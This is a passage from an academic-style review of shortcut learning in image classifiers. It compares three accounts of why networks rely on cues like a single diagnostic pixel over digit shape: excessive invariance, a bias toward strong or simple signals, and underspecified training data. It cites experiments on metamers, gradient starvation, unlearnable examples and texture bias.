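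In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people recognise the objects in metamers. To make each metamer, they recorded a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen stage, then adjusted random noise until it gave nearly the same activations. They kept the result only if the activations matched much better than those of random pairs of images and the network gave both images the same class. Participants then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

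People recognised metamers from early stages of the networks well, but their performance was close to guessing for the latest stages, where many of the images looked like noise. This held for all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Listeners also could not understand late-stage metamers of networks that recognise spoken words. Unlike the search by Jacobsen and colleagues, the search for metamers did not start from a picture of another object, so it had no built-in tendency to produce something misleading.

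The study supports the claim that trained networks are invariant to changes that matter to people, but it gives reason to doubt that cross-entropy on class labels is the main cause. Feather and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels by giving similar activations to different versions of the same picture. People found metamers from the late stages of these networks nearly as hard to recognise as those from networks trained with labels. So either something else about the networks produces the invariance, or the two kinds of training produce it in different ways.

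How human-like a network appears depends heavily on how researchers search for metamers. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) also started from noise and matched the activations of a target image. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the target or the original noise. People chose the target 5.33% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 99.50% of the time for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which had also learned from images altered to cause errors.

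These figures come from a search that was not steered towards images of any particular appearance. When Nanda and colleagues steered the search towards smooth, natural-looking images, even the standard network's metamers had some of the target's colours and patterns. When they steered it towards images that looked unlike the target, the adversarially trained network also produced metamers that did not resemble the target. Nanda and colleagues recommend the unsteered search for comparing networks.

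In assessing the account of Jacobsen and colleagues, we should therefore separate whether a network has some excessive invariance from what a typical member of the pre-image looks like. A single unrecognisable metamer is enough to prove that the network has some excessive invariance, and a deliberately hostile search is a fair way to find one. But such a search tells us little about typical members. Even a neutral search gives only a rough idea of them because, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, it may not sample all of a network's metamers evenly.

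Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers either, and across the vision networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones that other networks recognised best. Most of the excess invariance therefore seems to be specific to the individual network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. Its late-layer metamers were unrecognisable when matched to a single network, but could look natural and recognisable when matched to several networks at once.

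### Do metamers lie outside the natural data?

One objection is that a classifier's response to noise-like images may not matter, because it learns from photographs or digits, and no camera or pen would ever produce such images.

Jacobsen and colleagues state the condition under which metameric sampling would give natural images. The semantic and nuisance variables must be statistically independent:

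P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s) P(z_n).

This condition can't hold in the cases of interest. If z_n contains a recognisable 8, and the classifier normally gives high scores to 8s, then we can infer a good deal about z_s from z_n. The logits for a 3 will hardly ever occur with the strokes of an 8 among natural digits. We can reach the same conclusion without probability theory. If two images have different true labels but the same predicted class, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them, so a classifier that made no errors on natural images would have no such pairs among those images.

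So metamers provide very little evidence about accuracy on ordinary test images. The objection is weaker when the subject is distribution shift, because a shift by definition takes the classifier outside its training data. For a network trained on shiftMNIST, even a plain digit is a kind of image that never occurred in training. Similarly, the altered point in the spheres example lies exactly on the outer sphere and belongs to its class, but random sampling would almost never produce a point in that region.

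Several researchers have looked for invariances while keeping the images natural. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an image generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their logits. The generator also received random numbers, so it could produce different pictures from the same logits. The reconstructions preserved much of the original's colour, texture and background. When only the random numbers changed, the pictures differed mostly in small details of shape, pose, size and position, which we would want a classifier to be invariant to.

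This seems to contradict Jacobsen and colleagues, but the generator had learned to produce plausible photographs, so it was unlikely to return a strange metamer even if many existed. Teterwak and colleagues also ran the reconstructions back through the standard ResNet. Even among those made from correctly classified photographs, only 49.3% got the same class as the original, so about half fell outside the decision pre-image, the largest of the three sets. The study is good evidence that logits retain a lot of visual detail, but weaker evidence about which other images share those logits.

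In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) also used a generator trained on natural images, but they searched for large differences. Their method keeps the activation of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", as steady as possible while changing the activations at an earlier stage as much as possible. Large changes at the pixel level mainly altered brightness and contrast, while changes at a middle layer altered texture and changes at a deep layer altered pose.

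For standard networks, Tausani and colleagues' images became easier to interpret when the search changed the representation in a deep layer, whereas Feather and colleagues had found the opposite trend across stages. But Feather and colleagues matched a whole stage, and with it every later stage, while Tausani and colleagues only roughly preserved one unit's activation. In their validation test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, that activation fell by 34% on average. The contrast shows that "late layers are less human-like" is too simple a summary, but because the methods differ, it doesn't prove that either group was wrong.

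In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a generator to make 1,008 natural-looking images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. One might return "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the same two classes. On images made to target them, the four classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

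The figures near 50% partly reflect the design of the test. The two classifiers in each pair disagree about the image, and the participant must choose one of their answers, so the average over each pair has to be 50%. A single classifier could still have done much better than its rivals. In a simulation where one classifier shared people's category boundaries, it reached 85.5% to 87.9%, and none of the four tested classifiers came close. This constraint doesn't apply to the 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

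These images show that classifiers and people can draw category boundaries in different places, even when the pictures contain object-like forms that people largely agree on how to identify. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole problem as an effect of visual noise. The images are not metamers, however, because nobody matched the activations they produce to those of a second image.

### From shared activations to the cause of the failure

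Even if networks have unrecognisable metamers, it doesn't follow that invariance causes the failures on shiftMNIST. Like any misclassified image, a metamer can count as either type of adversarial example, depending on the reference image, so we can't tell from the image alone which description gives the cause.

Invariance on the training images doesn't guarantee failure on the test images, either. A counterexample is the hypothetical network that detects the strokes perfectly but gives the pixel more weight. Its decision was completely invariant to the strokes in training, but its logits varied with them, so the stricter definition, which requires equal logits, excludes this case.

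If we look only at images without the pixel, saying that the network is too invariant to the strokes comes close to restating its error rate, because a network that gives many different digits the same label must misclassify most of them. The explanation adds something only if we measure invariance independently of the failure it is supposed to explain.

Human recognition of metamers is one such measure, and so far it doesn't predict how well networks perform under distribution shift. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision networks on two collections of altered or unusual images. If excessive invariance were the main cause of failure, networks with more recognisable metamers should have performed better, but the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, neither reliably different from zero. The images, which included corrupted photographs and line drawings, don't test what happens when a shortcut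 is missing, so a link might still exist for shifts like shiftMNIST. But the result counts against excessive invariance as a general explanation of errors under distribution shift.

In a comparison closer to textured shiftMNIST, Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on stylised photographs, whose altered textures make a network rely more on shape. This training reduces reliance on texture, a known shortcut, but it did not make the metamers easier to recognise. A network can therefore depend less on a misleading cue and remain just as invariant by this measure.

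The invariances in shiftMNIST and the metamer studies may also differ in kind. In shiftMNIST, every network receives the same pixel, and both architectures in the original experiments relied on it to some extent. In the metamer studies, most of the invariances are specific to one network, even among networks trained on the same images. An explanation based on redundant information in the training data fits the shiftMNIST results better than the metamer results.

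The most direct support for Jacobsen and colleagues' view comes from their own shiftMNIST experiments, where the invertible network made substantially fewer errors when they trained it with a loss designed to counter excessive invariance.

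## Second view: the network follows the strongest or simplest signal

The excessive-invariance account doesn't explain why a network relies on the pixel rather than the strokes. Other researchers argue that training favours whichever feature gives the strongest or simplest signal. Once that feature is enough to classify the training images, training does almost nothing to make the network respond to the others. On this view, the network's insensitivity to the digit is a by-product of its reliance on the pixel.

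An experimenter can test this view by keeping the loss fixed and changing only how strong or simple the features are. If the view is right, that change should determine which feature the network uses. A network that ignores a feature should also learn it readily once the competing feature is removed.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, one for the pixel and one for the digit. The label y is +1 or −1, the pixel input is 3y and the digit input is y. Both inputs always indicate the right class, but the pixel's signal is three times as strong. With weights a and b, the classifier computes the score

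a(3y) + b(y) = (3a + b)y

and returns its sign. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right.

Many pairs of weights (a, b) give a margin of 1. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, build on a known result about linear classifiers. If the classes are separable, gradient descent on a loss like cross-entropy eventually leads towards the solution with the smallest norm, √(a² + b²).

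| Solution with a margin of 1 | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Pixel only | 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Smallest norm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The smallest-norm solution gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of its margin from the pixel and 0.1 from the digit. The pixel is three times as strong as the digit but contributes nine times as much, because its weight is also three times as large. In general, if the pixel is s times as strong as the digit, the digit contributes 1/(s² + 1) of the margin.

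If we remove the pixel, the score is 0.1y, so the answer is still right but with a tenth of the original margin. If we reverse the pixel so that it indicates the other class, the score is (−0.9 + 0.1)y = −0.8y, so the answer is wrong.

Replacing the single digit input with hundreds of stroke measurements doesn't change the result when the pixel is missing. If the pixel supplies a share u of the margin, the stroke weights need to supply only 1 − u. The smallest weights that do so are those of a classifier trained on plain digits, all multiplied by 1 − u. Multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so without the pixel this classifier would give the same answers as the one trained on plain digits.

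The example therefore explains why a classifier relies on the stronger signal, and why it fails when a cue indicates the wrong class, as the background usually does in textured shiftMNIST. It does not explain why the ResNet misclassified 73.80% of the digits in binary shiftMNIST, where the cue was absent.

Real networks differ from the example in at least two ways that could matter. They start from random weights, which add an amount to the score that is unrelated to the class. A random contribution of 0.5 can overturn a margin of 0.1 but not a margin of 1. Deep networks also have to learn their stroke detectors during training, whereas the example supplies the digit as a ready-made input.

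### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along its range.

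In one proven case, a network with one hidden layer is trained on data in which a single-threshold feature and a three-band feature each predict the label perfectly. The trained network relies almost entirely on the single-threshold feature, and its weights for the three-band feature stay close to their random starting values. If the same happens to the stroke detectors in a ResNet, removing the pixel would leave a mostly random score, which would explain the errors that the linear example can't.

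The proof uses the hinge loss, which falls to exactly zero once an image has a large enough margin, so simplicity bias doesn't require cross-entropy. But both losses fall little further once the network classifies an image confidently, so the proof doesn't show that the choice of loss is irrelevant.

Shah and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. After training, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images, so that the shuffled part no longer predicted the label. Four standard convolutional networks had classified the original images perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs left both their accuracy and, essentially, their logits unchanged. Yet one of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4%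 accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In this experiment, the network ignores the cars and trucks and relies on MNIST digits, which networks neglect in shiftMNIST. Whether a network relies on digits therefore depends on the feature they compete with, not on any inherent difficulty in learning them. Shah and colleagues found the same in their artificial data. When one simple feature was available, networks ignored all the complex features, even when there were 249 of them, but learned them to 100% accuracy once the simple one was removed. Shah and colleagues present insensitivity to changes in an image's true class as a consequence of simplicity bias, which is the causal order the second view requires.

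In another test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still used the simple one and scored 94.0 to 94.9% on test data. The idea that one sufficient feature leaves nothing more to learn does not easily explain this, because the simple feature was not sufficient. However, the networks got 98.4 to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they apparently memorised many of the exceptions, which would also have weakened the training signal for the complex features.

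Counting linear pieces works for artificial data, but there is no agreed way to do it for handwriting or photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. Shortcut features also still lack a unified formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Without such definitions, researchers may call a feature simple just because networks learn it, which makes the explanation circular. The single pixel is one of the clearer cases of a simple feature, since a network needs only one weight per class to read it.

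### Gradient starvation

In gradient starvation, a feature that the network learns quickly can prevent it from learning others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The cause is the shrinking training signal described in the cross-entropy argument.

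Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, added an account of which feature dominates. They studied very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights during training. They split what the network can learn into separate directions, each with a strength that depends on the network and the training data. For two classes and two features that partly occur in the same examples, they proved that increasing the strength of the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the linear example, the digit's share of the margin likewise falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to about 0.01 as the pixel's strength rises from 1 to 3 to 10.

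Pezeshki and colleagues showed how abrupt the effect can be by training a network on two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

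Pezeshki and colleagues list excessive invariance among the consequences of gradient starvation. They also retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn chess from the book, but it needs only the arrows to get every answer right. In their view, the problem is that nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

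They tested the mechanism by changing the loss to penalise large logits instead of large weights. In their theory, this method, called spectral decoupling, stops a strong feature from suppressing a weak one. They trained networks to classify coloured MNIST digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

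When Pezeshki and colleagues showed the networks colours without digits, both the ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling still followed the colour. The ordinary network was completely confident. The other was less confident, and the digit's strokes could outweigh the colour when they were present. Spectral decoupling had made the network learn the digit while still using the colour.

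The size of the improvement is less certain, because Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods using the test environment. The experiment also doesn't isolate the strength of the colour signal, because colour predicted the training labels more often than the digit did. A quarter of those labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Even an optimal predictor based only on the training data would have relied heavily on colour.

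### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. They varied availability by making a feature larger or hiding it behind non-linear transformations. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When neither feature is perfect, the best classifier often uses both, so a network is biased only if it relies on the shortcut more than that classifier does.

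Hermann and colleagues found that when two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, the networks relied more on the available feature even when it was right less often. In one experiment, this shortcut feature was right 85% of the time and the other feature 90%, but the shortcut was 64 times larger. The networks were biased towards the shortcut, and the bias grew as the researchers added layers.

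The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. A ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, and it could rely more on a circle four times as large even when the circle's colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, reducing the area of the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird. These experiments are good evidence for the second view because they used the same kind of network and changed only the images.

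Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with a standard non-linearity do. This is consistent with the linear example, where the stronger input supplied 90% of the margin, because the theorem measures bias by how the shape of the learned function changes when the experimenter rescales one feature slightly, after correcting for the function's overall size. In the linear case, rescaling changes only the overall size, so the measure is zero. The function still weights the two features by the squares of their strengths, so strengths of 3 and 1 give the same 9 to 1 ratio as in the example. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a linear classifier to share its margin equally between the features.

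In the proof, a non-linear network given two equally predictive features is always biased towards the more available one. The proof applies to very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a ResNet.

The finding about area is hard to reconcile with shiftMNIST, where networks rely on a single pixel over digit strokes that cover many. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* also reports that networks rely more on features with more pixels, but it argues that noise matters too, and the single pixel has essentially none. This is plausible, but the proposed formula subtracts several kinds of noise from a pixel count without putting them in common units, so it can't predict whether networks will prefer a clean pixel to a large but variable digit.

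### Geometric skew

Natural cues are rarely perfect, and in the linear example even one exception would change the outcome. Suppose we add a training image whose pixel indicates the wrong class. The weights now have to satisfy both

3a + b ≥ 1 and −3a + b ≥ 1.

The smallest-norm solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the classifier ignores the pixel. Nagarajan and colleagues start by asking why trained classifiers so often rely on cues that have exceptions, if a few exceptions are enough to make a linear classifier ignore a misleading cue.

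Nagarajan and colleagues answer that real images of one class are not all equally easy to classify. When they trained linear classifiers on MNIST, the weight norm needed for a margin of 1 grew with the number of images, probably because larger sets contain more difficult cases. The exceptions to a cue are few, so a classifier can fit them using the digit with fairly small weights. It can then use the cue for the many images where the cue matches the label. This combination has a smaller norm than using the digit for every image. They call the difference between the two norms a geometric skew.

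Let r be the norm needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the norm needed to fit all the images, in both cases without using the cue. For a cue with the values +1 and −1, they proved that the weight on the cue is at least

1 − 2√r.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. As the exceptions disappear, r approaches 0 and the weight approaches 1. Reversing the cue then lowers a margin of 1 by about 2, which makes the answer wrong.

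shiftMNIST is the extreme case because it has no exceptions. Removing the pixel would lower a margin of 1 to just above 0, leaving far less than in the linear example. The classifier would still classify the training digits correctly, but a tiny disturbance could change its answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues traced a second problem, which they call statistical skew, to how long training takes. Early in training, every image has a similar influence on the weights, so a cue that is right in most images quickly gains weight. Gradient descent may eventually remove this weight, but extremely slowly. To isolate the effect, they copied the images that agreed with a cue until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then relied more on the cue, even though copying images doesn't change the smallest-norm solution.

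These results weaken any account based on simplicity alone. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which the intended feature was perfectly predictive and needed only a linear boundary, yet classifiers still relied on an imperfect cue. They conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure of this kind.

### A diagnostic pixel in photographs

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tried a harder case than a pixel on a blank MNIST border. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the class, with slight random variation between images. They reported results for two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs.

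Both networks were almost perfect on test images with the pixel for their own class. With the pixel for another class, accuracy was at or below the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks were mostly following the pixel. With no pixel, VGG-16 was close to guessing and ResNet-101 was somewhat better. Pretraining, which the MNIST experiments did not test, therefore did not prevent the networks from relying on the pixel.

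Malhotra and colleagues then trained VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to nearly 90% accuracy before training it on images with the pixel. Its accuracy then fell to 0% on images with another class's pixel and close to chance on images with no pixel. Gradient starvation explains why a network might never learn about shape, but not why it would lose what it had already learned. Something else must have changed the weights that the network had used for shape, as it did in Monin's runs, where accuracy without the pixel first rose and then fell.

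In a further experiment, only three of the ten classes had a marker pixel. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs, with nearly 90% accuracy. For the three marked classes, it still depended on the pixel and did worse than guessing when the pixel was missing. So the network could learn about objects while also learning to use the pixels, but it did so only for the classes that required it.

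Leaving the pixel out of some training images improved accuracy on images without it. This accuracy was around 70% when 90% of the training images had the pixel. It rose further when only 70% had it, but stayed below the roughly 90% of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Adding a penalty on large weights made the results worse, which agrees with the linear example, where the search for small weights favours the strong pixel.

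Malhotra and colleagues also tried to weaken the pixel's signal. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 Gabor filters, which, like cells in the early visual cortex, respond to edges and bars of particular widths and directions. Training could change only the later layers. When the filters had a wavelength of about 4 or 5 pixels or more, accuracy was nearly the same with the right pixel, the wrong pixel and no pixel.

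This result favours the second view because the loss was still cross-entropy and the pixel still predicted the class. It would be less convincing if the filters had erased the pixel, since a network can't use information it doesn't receive, whichever view is right. A single bright pixel should still leave a faint pattern after filtering, but Malhotra and colleagues did not measure how much of that pattern the later layers could detect.

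The filters also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 from around 95% to around 70%, partly because the filtered network used grey images and a narrow range of wavelengths. Malhotra and colleagues point out that a larger cue would pass through the filters, and the network would presumably use it. The filters block one kind of shortcut but don't give the network a general preference for shape.

### One-Pixel Shortcut and unlearnable examples

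Wu and colleagues developed their one-pixel change to protect data. People could alter their photographs before publishing them, so that a network trained on them without permission would do badly on unaltered photographs. Researchers call such altered images unlearnable examples. An earlier method uses a second network to find faint noise that minimizes the training loss, then adds that noise to the whole image.

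One-Pixel Shortcut needs no second network. For each class, it tries every position in the 32 by 32 image with eight extreme colours, which gives 8,192 candidates. It scores each candidate by the average change it would make to the images of that class, divided by how much that change varies between images. This rule is close to choosing the feature with the strongest signal and the least noise. The search took about 30 seconds, compared with half an hour for the earlier method.

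After training on the altered images, a ResNet-18 classified 15.56% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. Versions of another convolutional network, with between 0.37 million and 145.84 million weights, scored 14.74 to 21.75%, with no clear trend by size. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing.

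Wu and colleagues used a shuffling test to check what the network had learned. They took the pixel change from one image, applied it to a different image, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the class of the first image. The network trained with the shortcut scored 72.43%, while a network trained on unaltered images scored 9.82%. The test may understate how closely the network followed the pixel, because they transferred the change in colour rather than the final colour, so the pixel would often have ended up with a colour it did not have in the training images.

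Two small vision transformers did about as badly as the convolutional networks, with accuracy falling from 87.46% to 18.21% and from 88.98% to 17.95%. Suhail and Sethi had found that a white patch affected transformers more than other architectures, but here the transformers did slightly better than the ResNet-18. The ranking of the architectures seems to depend on the cue or the training settings, but all of the architectures show the large drop.

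Wu and colleagues also tried several defences, always testing on unaltered photographs:

| Training method | Unaltered training images | Noise over whole image | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| Adversarial training | 82.72% | 83.02% | 11.08% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 38.18% | 33.13% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 51.66% | 71.18% |
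| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 36.26% | 79.70% |

Adversarial training worked against the noise but not against the shortcut pixel. Here it could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, which is enough to hide faint noise. The pixel's extreme colour is usually too far from the original for such a small change to disguise it.

Cutout, which covers a random square in each training image, worked much better against the pixel. Whenever the square hides the pixel, the network has to use the rest of the photograph. RandAugment, which distorts images at random, can also move or change the pixel. The best combination recovered most of the lost accuracy but fell 15 points short of training on unaltered images. The protection weakens as the shortcut grows. With RandAugment, accuracy fell from 71.18% for one altered pixel to 46.45% for two and 33.51% for four.

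Wu and colleagues argue that the network learns the shortcut because its weights don't have to move as far. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights had moved much less from their starting values with the shortcut in the images than without it. A network trained on ordinary images classified the altered ones almost perfectly, so a solution that used the photographs' content also existed, but it was farther from the starting weights. This resembles the linear example's preference for small weights, except that the relevant quantity is the weights' distance from their starting values rather than their norm.

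### Do convolutional networks neglect shape by nature?

If their architecture made convolutional networks poor at using shape, strokes would always be a weak signal for them. The main evidence for this idea comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), which used images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually identified the image as a cat, while standard convolutional networks classified it as an elephant. But training on a suitable dataset could change the networks' preference to shape.

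Later work has questioned both the cause of this texture bias and how it was measured. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that training with colour distortion, noise and blur reduced the bias, while random cropping increased it. Models that replaced convolution with self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers, had a similar bias to ordinary convolutional networks.

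The test images also contain more texture than shape, because the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* reports that masking the background raised the share of shape answers, among those that matched either the shape or the texture, from 21.4% to 66.3% for the same trained ResNet-50. Halving the size of the masked object raised it to 87.7%. Because this share changes so much with the area of the texture, it can't be a fixed property of the network.

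Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided conflicts between shape and texture altogether. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape. A smoothing filter weakened texture, and converting the image to grey removed colour. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

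| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training. The kind of image also mattered, since networks with the same architecture and basic training method depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial photographs.

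The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the treatments were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 18% of the shape signal. This could explain part of the difference in accuracy. The comparison between people and networks doesn't have this problem, since both saw the same altered images.

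In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias is built into convolutional networks because their filters respond to small areas and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values, discards exact positions. Kayyam trained networks on small images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. When the test images reversed this pairing, the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

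Kayyam objects that Burgert and colleagues' treatments do not fully remove any feature, a limitation that Burgert's group acknowledges. According to the abstract of Kayyam's position paper, *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments rather than the arrangement of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues also found that the basic ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape. The two sides disagree mainly about whether local contours count as shape and whether training can change the result.

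Kayyam's experiment doesn't establish that convolution is the cause. A multilayer perceptron, which has neither local filters nor pooling, also did better with texture than with shape. The stripes and dots may have been the stronger signal in these images, which would fit the second view. Kayyam did shift the balance towards shape by forcing most of a convolutional network's activations to zero, which suggests that architecture has some influence. But the modified network did no better on textured versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

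A better test would measure shape and texture separately, using cues that are equally easy to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that the usual ratio is misleading because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they gave the correct shape for only 4% of the original conflict images and the correct texture for 21%. With clearer images that Kim and colleagues made for each feature separately, the figures rose to 46% and 63%. Convolutional networks can evidently use shape much better than results on the older images suggested.

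## Third view: the training data do not say which feature matters

In the first two views, the network's reliance on the pixel comes from a fault in the loss or in the way networks learn. In the third view, relying on the pixel is not a mistake by the standard used in training. People would dismiss the pixel as irrelevant because they already know what digits are, but the network has only the labelled images.

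### The argument and its premises

We can write the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training judges a network only by its loss on the labelled training images.
2. A pixel rule, a stroke rule and mixtures of the two can all classify these images without error.
3. The pixel is irrelevant because of how the oracle labels other images, in which the pixel is missing or contradicts the strokes.
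4. The training set contains no images of that kind.
5. So a network that classifies by the pixel makes no mistake by the standard used in training.

The first premise describes ordinary training accurately. Checking the network on an i.i.d. test set would not change this, because those images have the pixel too. But the classifier is still a failure by the standard of someone who wants a machine to read digits.

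The second premise is about errors, but rules with equal errors can have different losses. Cross-entropy may slightly favour a mixture that relies heavily on the pixel, as in the linear example. The premise is false for most natural cues, including the hospital in the pneumonia example.

The third and fourth premises need some care, because the training labels are the oracle's answers. The data lack only the oracle's answers for images that the rules would label differently. A single training image of a 3 with the pixel for 8s, labelled as a 3, would make the fourth premise false. However, Nagarajan and colleagues' results suggest that a few such exceptions would not stop a network from relying on the pixel.

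The conclusion applies equally to a network that classifies by the strokes. Like the argument from cross-entropy, it does not explain why networks so often classify by the pixel instead. We still need something like the second view to explain that.

The third view differs from the first mainly in its remedy. Jacobsen and colleagues also hold that cross-entropy leaves the choice of rule open, but they conclude that the loss should change. On the third view, the data have to change, because no loss could identify the pixel as the irrelevant feature from these images alone.

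### Many rules that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data.

One of their examples is an epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but the first leads to a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 15%.

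D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which the best model for the training data has to use the misleading feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so ignoring the ink would have lowered training accuracy. In shiftMNIST, a model can ignore the pixel without losing training accuracy, because the strokes are enough to identify the digit.

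Networks trained in the same way should share the same defects if the problem is structural, but may differ if it is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. On heavily pixelated photographs it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones.

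Monin's runs on MNIST varied similarly with the seed. But underspecification alone would not lead us to expect every network in the original shiftMNIST table to do so much worse without the pixel. The training images fit more than one rule, and the networks' tendency to rely on strong or simple signals then seems to make them more likely to use the pixel.

### Predictive features that people do not use

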